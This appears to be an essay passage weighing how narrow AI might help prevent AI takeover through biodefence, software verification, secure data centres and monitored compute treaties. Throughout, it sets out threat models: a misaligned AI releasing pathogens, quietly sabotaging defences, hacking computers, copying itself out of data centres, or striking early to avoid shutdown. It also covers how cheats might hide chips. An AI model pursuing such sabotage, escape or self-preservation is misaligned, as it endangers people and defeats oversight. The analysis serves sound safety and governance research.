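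These are only the chances that the researchers would be in time, and the researchers might still fail. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's survey, who spent several years studying enhancement before switching to AI alignment, doubts there is enough time for even one generation of enhanced people to grow up. Benson-Tilsen thinks there probably is. Both may be right about the technology and disagree only about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

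### Where narrow AI would help

Narrow AI has already removed an obstacle in brain mapping. Software traces neurons through the images, but people have to find and correct its mistakes. E11 Bio (2024) put this proofreading at more than 95% of the cost of a connectome. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimated that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years.

Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, cuts the human work by a factor of about 80. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the work would fall from 100,000 person-years to 1,250. PATHFINDER judges whether two fragments belong to the same cell, using what it learned about the look of real neurons from thousands of examples that people had checked. It is about as safe as AlphaFold.

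Most of the remaining obstacles are physical. The memo estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes, even with better optics than current systems use. Technicians would also have to prepare 1.2 million small blocks of tissue, each needing four or five days of processing and imaging. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning. So even if AGI arrived tomorrow and took over the intellectual work, the first human emulation would probably take roughly another year, according to the memo.

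Genetics has similar limits. An AI could improve predictions of intelligence if researchers gave it more people's DNA and test results, and it might help them find the right chemical marks for an embryo. But it could not make children grow up faster or make a method legal, and it could not show that the method was safe over a lifetime without data from people who had lived with its effects.

These candidates easily meet the condition that people could not soon get the result without AI, but people probably could not get it soon with a narrow AI either.

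### A halt with an exception for biology

In his 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large AI training runs. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces a passage in which he considers one exception. If he could write the laws freely, he "might" exempt AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, provided they were not trained on internet text and their training stopped before they began to talk or plan. He added that if the exemption complicated matters at all, he would immediately drop it and shut everything down.

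Yudkowsky thought narrow AI systems might be safe enough to exempt from a halt in AI development, but he did not suggest that they could replace one. AlphaFold and PATHFINDER might qualify, but general language models would not, even when biologists use them. Brain research would be an awkward case, because a permitted AI might help scientists discover how the cortex learns, and that discovery might help somebody build a forbidden AI.

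Yudkowsky also wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take 30 years or more. A halt that long would give one generation of enhanced children time to grow up and start work, if the enhancement technology were ready near the beginning. An AI limited to biology could help develop it in time.

According to the memo, emulation would be of little use unless countries agree to a moratorium, because ordinary AI would otherwise be cheaper, faster and available sooner. The memo puts the chance that emulations are useful and the world coordinates well enough to wait for them at only about 1%. Even then, $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days.

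Benson-Tilsen observes that delaying AGI helps only if people have some way out of the danger. Much more capable researchers could provide one, which would give a long halt a purpose it might otherwise lack. But people would have to achieve the halt first, with the abilities they already have.

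## Would a biological countermeasure be enough?

Biology might also protect people from advanced AI more directly. An AI, or people using one, could kill on an enormous scale with an engineered pandemic. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities and kills nearly everyone. A defence that made such an attack fail would work even if AI developers agreed to nothing. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that technologies already in development would make such a "clean victory" for the AI much less realistic.

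### How much does AI help people misuse biology?

AI does well on biology tests taken at a computer. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models scored about 52% on a test of practical virology, compared with 22% for experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

Work in a real laboratory is harder. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), but the AI group got further through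 the intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the team's best estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made no difference. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The result is already somewhat dated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 are more accurate. Inexperience with laboratory work may therefore have held the novices back less than the trial suggested, and better models could remove part of the obstacle.

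Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* is more sceptical. It accepts that AI makes some steps easier and cheaper, but argues that people who worry about biological weapons neglect the other reasons successful ones have been so rare. Experts at a January 2026 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found it hard to measure how much AI adds to the danger, but many were confident that several layers of defence could reduce the risk now.

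### Masks, light and clean air

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He thinks preparing for engineered pathogens one by one is hopeless, because an attacker can always switch to another. But every pathogen has to get into the body, and the airways are the hardest route to block, so his plan, *The Four Pillars*, starts with masks.

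A mask with a protection factor of 100 reduces the particles its wearer inhales to 1/100 of what they would be without it. A disposable N95 mask has a factor of roughly 10 to 100. An elastomeric respirator, a rubber mask with replaceable filters, has a factor of 100 to more than 1,000 and costs $20 to $80. Its filters last six months, and the mask can be stored for at least ten years. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear masks that filter inhaled and exhaled air by a factor of 100, the healthy person inhales only 1/100 × 1/100, or one ten-thousandth, of the particles they otherwise would.

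In a very deadly pandemic, most people could stay at home, but the United States would still need between 12 and 45 million workers to run its power stations, water plants and hospitals. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie hopes to supply 30 million for less than $500 million by the end of 2027, which depends on bringing the price below $17 each. Somebody has to buy the respirators, store them near the workers and persuade people to wear them properly, and none of this has to wait for AI.

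People also need safe places to take their masks off. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages viruses and bacteria but barely penetrates the outer layer of skin, so lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Interventions* reports that far-UVC inactivates 99.8% of airborne pathogens in occupied spaces. The figure covers only airborne pathogens, so researchers need trials to learn how many infections the lamps prevent in ordinary buildings, where people also infect one another at close range and go in and out of rooms without lamps.

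Filters remove particles from the air, and some chemical vapours kill pathogens in it. One of these vapours, triethylene glycol, seems safe to breathe, though Snyder-Beattie wants more studies of how safe and effective it is. The United States already makes enough of it to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously.

Buterin estimates that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the airways' immune defences by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. With all three defences, that number would fall to about 0.8, and an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case.

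The calculation assumes that everyone has all three defences. If cleaner air reached only half of the places where people infect one another, it would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. Each measles case would then cause about two more, and the outbreak would keep growing. An AI might design a better lamp or filter, but people would still have to install it in millions of buildings.

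### Finding an outbreak early

These defences help only if people know they are in danger. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it, partly because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. An airborne disease with a similar delay could infect most of the world before anyone noticed.

PCR, the usual laboratory test for a virus, detects only the genetic sequences it was designed to find. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Snyder-Beattie aims to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it would have infected most of the world. If infections double every three days, they double ten times in a month and grow about a thousandfold, so the alarm would have to come by the time about 0.1% of people, or eight million, had been infected. He estimates that a programme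 to do this would cost less than $100 million a year.

AI could help judge whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, which Snyder-Beattie expects to be easier for an AI than designing the pathogen. But someone must first collect and sequence enough samples, and that accounts for most of the cost.

### Vaccines and drugs

Masks and clean rooms are meant to protect people until medicines are ready. A broad-spectrum vaccine or antiviral works against a family of viruses, so doctors could have it ready before they knew which virus they faced. AI could help more with designing these drugs than with the other defences. Red Queen Bio, a new company that designs treatments against bioterrorism, has raised $15 million.

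However, trials and manufacturing delayed the COVID-19 vaccines more than design did. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans outside the trials could not get it until December. Manufacturing could be an even greater obstacle in a worse catastrophe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Snyder-Beattie estimated that all US antibiotic production, including what farmers use, could protect only about 10% of the population if everyone needed a daily dose.

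Defenders also have to spend far more than attackers. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government paid over $1 billion for more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. Snyder-Beattie thinks an attack with such a virus might cost a thousandth as much or less. He writes in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* that even broad-spectrum drugs might be "hopelessly narrow or weak" against a determined attacker.

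It is also unclear who would pay. Few customers want a drug for a disease that does not exist yet, so companies depend on governments. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* notes that the US budget proposal for 2026 would cut $361 million from BARDA, the agency that funds much of this work.

### Does the defence need a narrow AI?

Respirators, lamps and sequencing fail the condition that the result must need AI, because people could soon get them without it. Snyder-Beattie once expected that protecting whole populations from the worst pathogens would take something like spacesuits and airlocks, which humanity could afford only after AGI had made it enormously richer. He now thinks existing respirators and air filters could protect a household even from those pathogens, and that today's philanthropists could afford to protect tens of millions of people.

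A broad-spectrum drug is more likely to need AI, but the AI that designed it might not be safe. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, Chivers (2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Someone who got hold of a narrow biology model might use it to attack people, even though the model itself would have no motive to do so. The filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested would offer little help, because a model that lacked information about dangerous viruses would probably be bad at designing drugs against them.

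Developers could keep such a model to themselves. Some already withhold details of their biological AI tools, partly to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general AI agents can recreate these tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to get better at this, which would make secrecy less effective.

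### Can a hostile AI choose another route?

The main reason to reject biological defence as a pivotal result is that it blocks only one way of killing people. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a discussion of Buterin's essay. He expects a misaligned superintelligence to find a better method than any people can describe in advance, so showing that one method would fail is not very reassuring.

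An AI could take power without using a pathogen. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could win if they quickly came to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. An AI might also break into the computers that essential services depend on. In *AI 2027*, the AI has already won the trust of the US government and filled large areas with factories before it releases a pathogen, so it would still have power over a population with excellent masks.

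Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any one strategy, including biological weapons. But he expects the most capable AI systems to develop the defences. If those systems were misaligned, they could fund many impressive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them.

Tom Davidson, who also took part in the discussion, suggested a way to catch this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that the company's staff would agree on what the omission meant. He argued that outsiders already have ideas about how OpenAI should prevent a dangerous concentration of power, but they can't agree on whether its failure to adopt them proves bad intentions.

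This objection is weaker for defences that people could build before such an AI existed. A misaligned AI in 2030 could not secretly sabotage the design of a respirator that had been tested and put in a warehouse in 2027. Getting people to prepare that early is difficult. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the psychosis that chatbots can induce, if defensive AI is supposed to stay ahead of harmful AI.

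In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that making society more resilient would be enough, even with powerful, well-behaved AI systems on humanity's side. Byrnes thinks people might not trust those systems enough to let them take the necessary measures.

### What would a perfect defence be worth?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI is 30%. Five of those percentage points come from people using AI to misuse biology, and 25 come from AI takeover. A perfect biological defence removes the five points. It also prevents any takeover in which the AI had no other route that would work. If these make up a share *s* of all takeovers, the defence lowers the risk by

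5 + 25*s* percentage points.

If every hostile AI has another route, *s* is zero and the risk falls from 30% to 25%. If one in ten has no other route, the risk falls to 22.5%. Cutting the risk by ten points, to 20%, would require *s* to be 20%. Cutting it by four-fifths, to 6%, would require *s* to be 76%, meaning that about three-quarters of hostile AIs capable of taking over with a pathogen could not do it any other way.

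Even five points is slightly too high. If the misuse would have happened first, the people saved by the defence would still face the later risk of takeover. In the example, takeover happens in 25 of the 95 cases without a biological catastrophe, or about 26%, so about 1.3 of the five points would be lost, leaving a gain of 3.7. Five points is also more than Snyder-Beattie's own estimate of a 1% to 3% chance, within our lifetimes, of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival.

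A gain of a few percentage points would still be very valuable, since five points would save about 400 million lives on average. The defences would also protect people from natural pandemics and accidents, and the first three parts of Snyder-Beattie's plan might cost less than $1 billion. On these figures, biological defence is an excellent use of money even if it falls far short of Arbital's standard for a pivotal act.

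### Would it stop an early attempt?

The share *s* could be much higher for the first AI systems that try to take over. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned AI might act while still weak. It might overestimate its chances. It might also expect its makers to shut it down or replace it within months, which would make even a small chance of success look better than waiting. Such an AI would have no factories or robot army, so a pathogen might be its most promising option if it could get people to do the laboratory work.

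Suppose ten of the 25 takeover points come from early AIs that depend on biology. If blocking them gave people enough time to prevent half of those takeovers altogether, the defence would be worth another five points, or about ten in all. That would deserve serious attention under a looser standard than Arbital's. But nobody has good evidence for either number, and an AI that could wait would try later by another route.

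Snyder-Beattie thinks strong defences might also discourage an attack, which he calls "deterrence by denial". Buterin agrees, and argues that the defences need not be perfect, because an AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose from an attack that only partly worked. This argument is less convincing for an AI that expects its makers to delete it. Such an AI has little to lose, so the defences would have to be good enough to stop its attack.

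An AI also would not necessarily need to kill everyone in its first attack. Snyder-Beattie mentions that it might use a pathogen to bring down civilisation, then rebuild from what was left and attack the survivors. Respirators for essential workers would be especially valuable in that case, because they would help keep industry and government running after the first attack.

Kokotajlo and Buterin disagree about how far this approach can go. Buterin would rather make people harder to hurt than hunt down everyone who might hurt them, which he compares to armouring sheep instead of killing wolves. Kokotajlo would also prefer armour where it is practical, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. He thinks the most powerful AI systems have to be aligned, whatever defences people have against weaker ones.

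Buterin's own case holds only if the hostile AI does not control the local authorities that run the defences, does not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves, and cannot hack the defences and switch them off. Respirators have no software to attack, but a worldwide network of sequencing machines and the systems that would warn people to put their respirators on both do.

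## Would securing the world's computers be enough?

A hostile AI would depend on computers for almost everything. It would run on them, use them to earn money and contact people, and perhaps copy itself to machines its makers did not control. Closing off easy ways to break into computers would use up some of what Christiano calls free energy. It would also protect other defences, such as outbreak warning systems, which a hostile AI might otherwise switch off.

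A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker make a computer do something its owner did not allow. AI is already very good at finding vulnerabilities. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that these OpenAI models could take over its hardest simulated company network on their own. An AI might therefore find and repair nearly all the vulnerabilities in the software the world relies on, or it might rewrite the most important programs and prove that each one meets a specification.

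Each repair helps more when fewer flaws remain. Suppose a company's computers have 200 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Repairing half the flaws lowers this only to 63%, but repairing all except ten lowers it to about 10%. A more capable attacker, with a 20% chance of finding each of the ten remaining flaws, would find at least one 89% of the time. A proof that no exploitable flaws remain would leave nothing for either attacker to find, so it holds up better as attackers become more capable.

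### How a proof rules out flaws

Suppose a program sets aside room for 32 characters and then copies in whatever password a user types. The program will work when testers try passwords of 5, 12 and 20 characters, but if someone types 40, the last eight overwrite whatever the computer had stored next. A skilled attacker can sometimes choose the extra characters so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude found a mistake of this kind in OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools.

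Formal verification covers every possible input at once. Here the specification is that the program never writes more than 32 characters into the space. Nobody can prove that the flawed program meets this specification, because a 33-character password is a counterexample. If a programmer adds a line that rejects passwords longer than 32 characters, the proof needs only two cases. A password of 32 characters or fewer fits, and if the password is longer, the program writes nothing.

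The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, and it controls what other programs can do with the computer. Its developers wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour, and in 2009 they finished proving that its C code does only what the specification allows. Anything they prove about the specification is therefore also true of the code. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe how they extended the proof to the binary instructions that the processor runs. They also proved that the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may access what.

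This took a lot of work for a small program. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof takes 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years. In slides from 2009, NICTA, the Australian research centre where the group worked, put the cost at $6 million and estimated that verifying a similar kernel would take six person-years, since the tools already existed.

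The developers found 16 bugs by testing and 460 during verification. About 150 of the 460 were in the specification, so even experts describing a small program made many mistakes about what it should do. Verification can expose a specification that contradicts itself or that no program could meet, but Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* notes that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

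The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the developers' model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. Some low-level code is assumed to be correct too, including the code that starts the kernel. And the proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing channels, which reveal secrets through how long a computer takes to do something. For example, if a program takes slightly longer to reject a password when the first letter is right, an attacker can work out the password one letter at a time. Finding an eight-letter password would then take at most 208 guesses, instead of up to about 209 billion.

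Verifying the kernel does not verify the programs that run on it. The kernel can stop a flawed email program from reading a banking program's files, but an attacker who takes over the email program can still read the email.

### Could AI verify everything else?

An operating system and its usual programs can have tens of millions of lines of code. At six person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying ten million lines would take 8,000 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the length. Verification is expensive mainly because it takes so much labour, as seL4's Gernot Heiser explains in *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). AI can now supply a lot of that labour. Gauss's proofs about packing spheres are about as long as the whole seL4 proof, and the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 85 times as long. Lines in different proof languages are only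 roughly comparable, however.

Verified software is one of the better candidates for a narrow AI because people could not soon do the work without AI, and a simple checker would reject a false proof, whatever the AI's goals. But somebody has to specify exactly what the software should do. Mathematicians have already stated the Riemann hypothesis exactly, whereas nobody has a complete specification for a web browser or a hospital's records system. A program's users may also rely on behaviour that its programmers never wrote down.

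An easier option is to translate old programs into a language that prevents common mistakes. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called TRACTOR to automate translation from C into Rust, which is designed to prevent memory errors. About two-thirds of the numbered flaws that Anthropic has published are memory errors like the one in OpenSC, so translation could prevent a large share of such flaws.

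The remaining third would be harder to prevent this way. One flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, let attackers forge the certificates that computers use to prove their identity. The program left out a necessary check, and a faithful translation would leave it out too.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The best-known projects look for flaws in existing software and try to repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model for this purpose. OpenAI announced a similar effort, Project Daybreak, in June.

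The number of known flaws has risen quickly. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the organisations that assign ID numbers to vulnerabilities recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the security company that supplied the figures, researchers found most of these flaws with AI's help.

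People have been much slower to fix software flaws than AI has been to find them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found with its models in open-source software. In November it marked 217 as fixed, while researchers had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. These numbers come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which also reports that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September, while Claude had produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

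The ledger makes progress look slower than it is. For the same date, Anthropic counts 629 flaws that maintainers have released repairs for. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this total includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and repair quietly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's September total as 421, so the number of repairs rose by about 200 in two months, not by the 15 that the ledger shows. Even so, maintainers had repaired only about an eighth of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

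Much of the delay comes from checking Claude's findings. Claude had found 37,966 possible flaws by early November, but outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. They confirmed 94% of those as real, though some were duplicates or bugs that maintainers would probably never fix. Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. Garrity found that it rated 91.5% of a sample as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

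Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a common tool for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. A maintainer who spends days on reports like these has less time for serious flaws.

AI can also write repairs, but not yet reliably. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested how well two leading models of mid-2026 could repair six serious flaws under a variety of conditions. The success rate was low, counting only repairs that blocked every known attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Some repairs blocked one route to a flaw and left others open, as if a programmer had limited the length of passwords on the login page but forgotten the page for resetting them. Others passed the tests without removing the cause of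 the flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Large companies can fix their own products faster. Oracle fixed a record 1,449 flaws in its July update, according to Carrier Management (2026), and Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times the usual number of fixes. So the gap between finding flaws and fixing them may be widest in software that a few volunteers maintain, and many companies build their products on such software.

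### A repair has to reach every machine

A repair protects only the computers whose owners install it. The ratings agency Moody's found in October 2026 that flaws attackers are already exploiting typically take three months to patch. Some devices never receive updates because their manufacturers have stopped supporting them or gone out of business.

Releasing a repair can make unrepaired machines less safe. If a new version of a program rejects passwords longer than 32 characters, an attacker who compares it with the old version can see exactly what was wrong. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to make such comparisons. The researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

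Still, attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) found that the number of flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026 equalled 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. This is good news about present-day crime, but an AI trying to take over as many computers as possible could use many more flaws than criminals do, since criminals have limited time and need only a few that work.

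People also keep writing new software. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) discusses small programs that AI writes on demand and users soon throw away. Flaws in these programs may never appear in a public registry, so nobody would issue a patch.

Even perfect software would leave hardware and people exposed. An attacker might tamper with a chip before the buyer receives it, or persuade an employee to hand over a password. Anthropic describes an attempt to steal $1.5 million from a bank by taking over a customer's email account and making fake phone calls. Repairing software can't prevent deception over the phone, although Anthropic's model did help the bank stop the transfer.

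### Attackers need the same skill

A list of previously unknown flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in its Astra model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* acknowledges that such abilities can strengthen defences and enable attacks "at unprecedented speed and scale". An AI that could find nearly every exploitable flaw would know how to break into most of the world's computers. It would not be passively safe, and Moonshot's experience suggests that it would be difficult to remove such an AI's knowledge of hacking without making it worse at programming.

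Defenders have some advantages. The company with the best model can search for flaws before anyone else has a comparable model, and programmers can check new software before they release it. Repairs also last, and once everybody has installed a repair, the attack it blocks stops working. If programmers introduced no new flaws, defenders would eventually fix all the old ones.

Securing the world's computers could take too long. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and the gap later narrowed. Seven months after Glasswing began, most of the flaws reported to maintainers still had no released fix. At that pace, attackers would have similar tools long before defenders had finished.

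A prover used only to verify software would be less helpful to attackers, because a successful proof gives them nothing to exploit, though a failed one may point to a flaw. This makes verification the safer form of this candidate, but it is also slower because it requires specifications.

### An AI that does not need to break in

Better security also does little against an AI that already has permission to use a system. Companies give AI agents access to email, source code and company accounts because the agents would be much less useful without it. If a company lets an agent install software on its servers, a perfectly verified operating system will carry out the agent's instructions, even when the agent is working against the company.

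Owners can give an AI less access to their computers and require a person to approve its important actions. But an AI that produces more work than its supervisors can read may persuade them to approve something harmful, and competition encourages companies to grant access freely. An AI shut out of other people's computers might also find another way to cause harm, as it might if it faced a biological defence.

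So even complete success would probably remove only some paths to takeover. It would help most against an early AI that had escaped its makers' control and needed to steal computing power before it could do anything else.

### Securing a few data centres

Securing only the limited number of data centres that run the most capable AI models would be a much smaller project and might achieve more for the effort. Their owners can install fixes on every machine, control who enters the building and choose hardware that is easier to check. They also have a commercial reason to prevent theft, because they could lose their lead if someone stole a model.

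A model's size also makes it harder to steal. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 2.8 terabytes if each needed one byte. Suppose a data centre sends its customers 100 gigabytes of text a day, and a thief could hide stolen data in 1% of it. Copying the model would take 2,800 days, or nearly eight years. The program that limits the outgoing data could be small enough to verify, perhaps not much larger than seL4. The same limit would make it harder for an AI to copy itself out of the data centre.

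How much time this bought would depend on how quickly rivals could catch up without stealing anything. Suppose a rival needs 18 months to match the leader by its own efforts but only three months with a stolen model. If the chance of theft is 60%, the leader can expect a lead of

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 18 = 9 months.

Cutting the chance of theft to 10% would lengthen the expected lead to 16.5 months, which could give the leader valuable time to work on alignment. But if the rival could catch up on its own in six months, the expected lead would grow only from 4.2 months to 5.7. The short lag of open-weight models suggests that the six-month case is closer to the present situation. Preventing theft of the model also wouldn't stop an employee from explaining the training method to a competitor, and its main ideas might fit on a few pages.

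Secure data centres could have a larger effect if governments restricted advanced AI. A thief could run a stolen model wherever there were enough chips, without the developer's safeguards and out of sight of any regulator. If models stayed where their developers had put them, inspectors would know where to look. Verified software could also keep records of chip use that a data centre's owner could not secretly change, which would make a limit on training easier to enforce. A narrow AI could help write and verify that software, but governments would first have to agree on a limit.

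## Could one result lead governments to stop dangerous AI?

Under an international limit on AI training, each government would restrain the developers in its own country, so no one would have to overpower rival developers. But a government that stops has reason to fear that others will carry on. A narrow AI might help by giving governments a way to check on one another, showing clearly that the danger is real, or improving how people argue and negotiate. A technical result could make an agreement possible if governments want to stop but cannot tell whether their rivals have stopped. If they do not want to stop, something would have to change their minds first.

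### How monitoring would work

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, which makes it easier to monitor than most software. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain how inspectors could take advantage of this. Companies would report which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

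1. the reports of what the chips did are accurate
2. the reported work was allowed
3. nobody used the same chips for other large projects
4. nobody has a large collection of chips that inspectors do not know about

Inspectors could check a company's report about training by repeating parts of the work. The company would save copies of its model at many stages, along with the data and code. Inspectors would choose some stages at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Suppose a company falsifies ten stages out of 1,000. Repeating 100 stages would expose the fraud about 65% of the time, and repeating 300 about 97% of the time.

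Companies will not want to hand their models to a foreign government. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, describes how one country could instead run an agreed test on its private data and show the other only the result, with proof that it used the right test and data. Chip makers already sell versions of this technology, called confidential computing, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current ones.

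Inspectors could look for unreported work by comparing the activity a data centre reports with what its chips could have done. If a data centre can do 100 units of work a day, and its owner reports 70 units of work and 10 of idle time, the inspectors need an explanation for the other 20. Power meters would show how hard the chips were working, and network taps would record the data passing between them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world rather than monitoring each chip. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow limits on how fast chips exchange data, so that companies could keep running existing chatbots but would struggle to train large new models.

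Baker and colleagues would add whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. These methods need little new technology, and an employee could expose a secret project even if every device failed. They work less well if a project involves only a few loyal people.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The devices are less ready. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress, and *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop whose participants were still planning small demonstrations of network taps. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few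 years if they made a serious effort.

A narrow AI could help verify the monitoring software and search the records for signs of cheating. Neither job would require it to act in the world, so it could plausibly be passively safe. But if people could build the monitoring system in a few years without it, the AI would mainly save time. That time could matter, because *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another MIRI report, warns that it may be very hard to build monitoring that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

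### Finding hidden chips

A cheat will look for the weakest check, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect to be the search for hidden chips. Inspectors can cut off power to a known data centre if they lose confidence in it. They can also track new chips, because so few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their smallest features.

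Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite US export controls.

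A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, and its large cooling towers stand out in satellite images. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single small study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government trying to hide a data centre might conceal one with well over 10,000 chips.

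An agreement with a higher limit on training runs could tolerate more hidden chips. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, while Aguirre's proposal sets the limit at 10²⁷. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a rough figure for an H100, then 1,000 hidden chips would reach MIRI's limit in 29 days and Aguirre's in about 79 years.

The higher limit would be much easier to enforce, but it might not stay safe. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years, and those 79 years would shrink to about a month. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms as well. Baker and colleagues doubt that limits on computing could hold indefinitely, and think countries should use the time gained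 to prepare defences.

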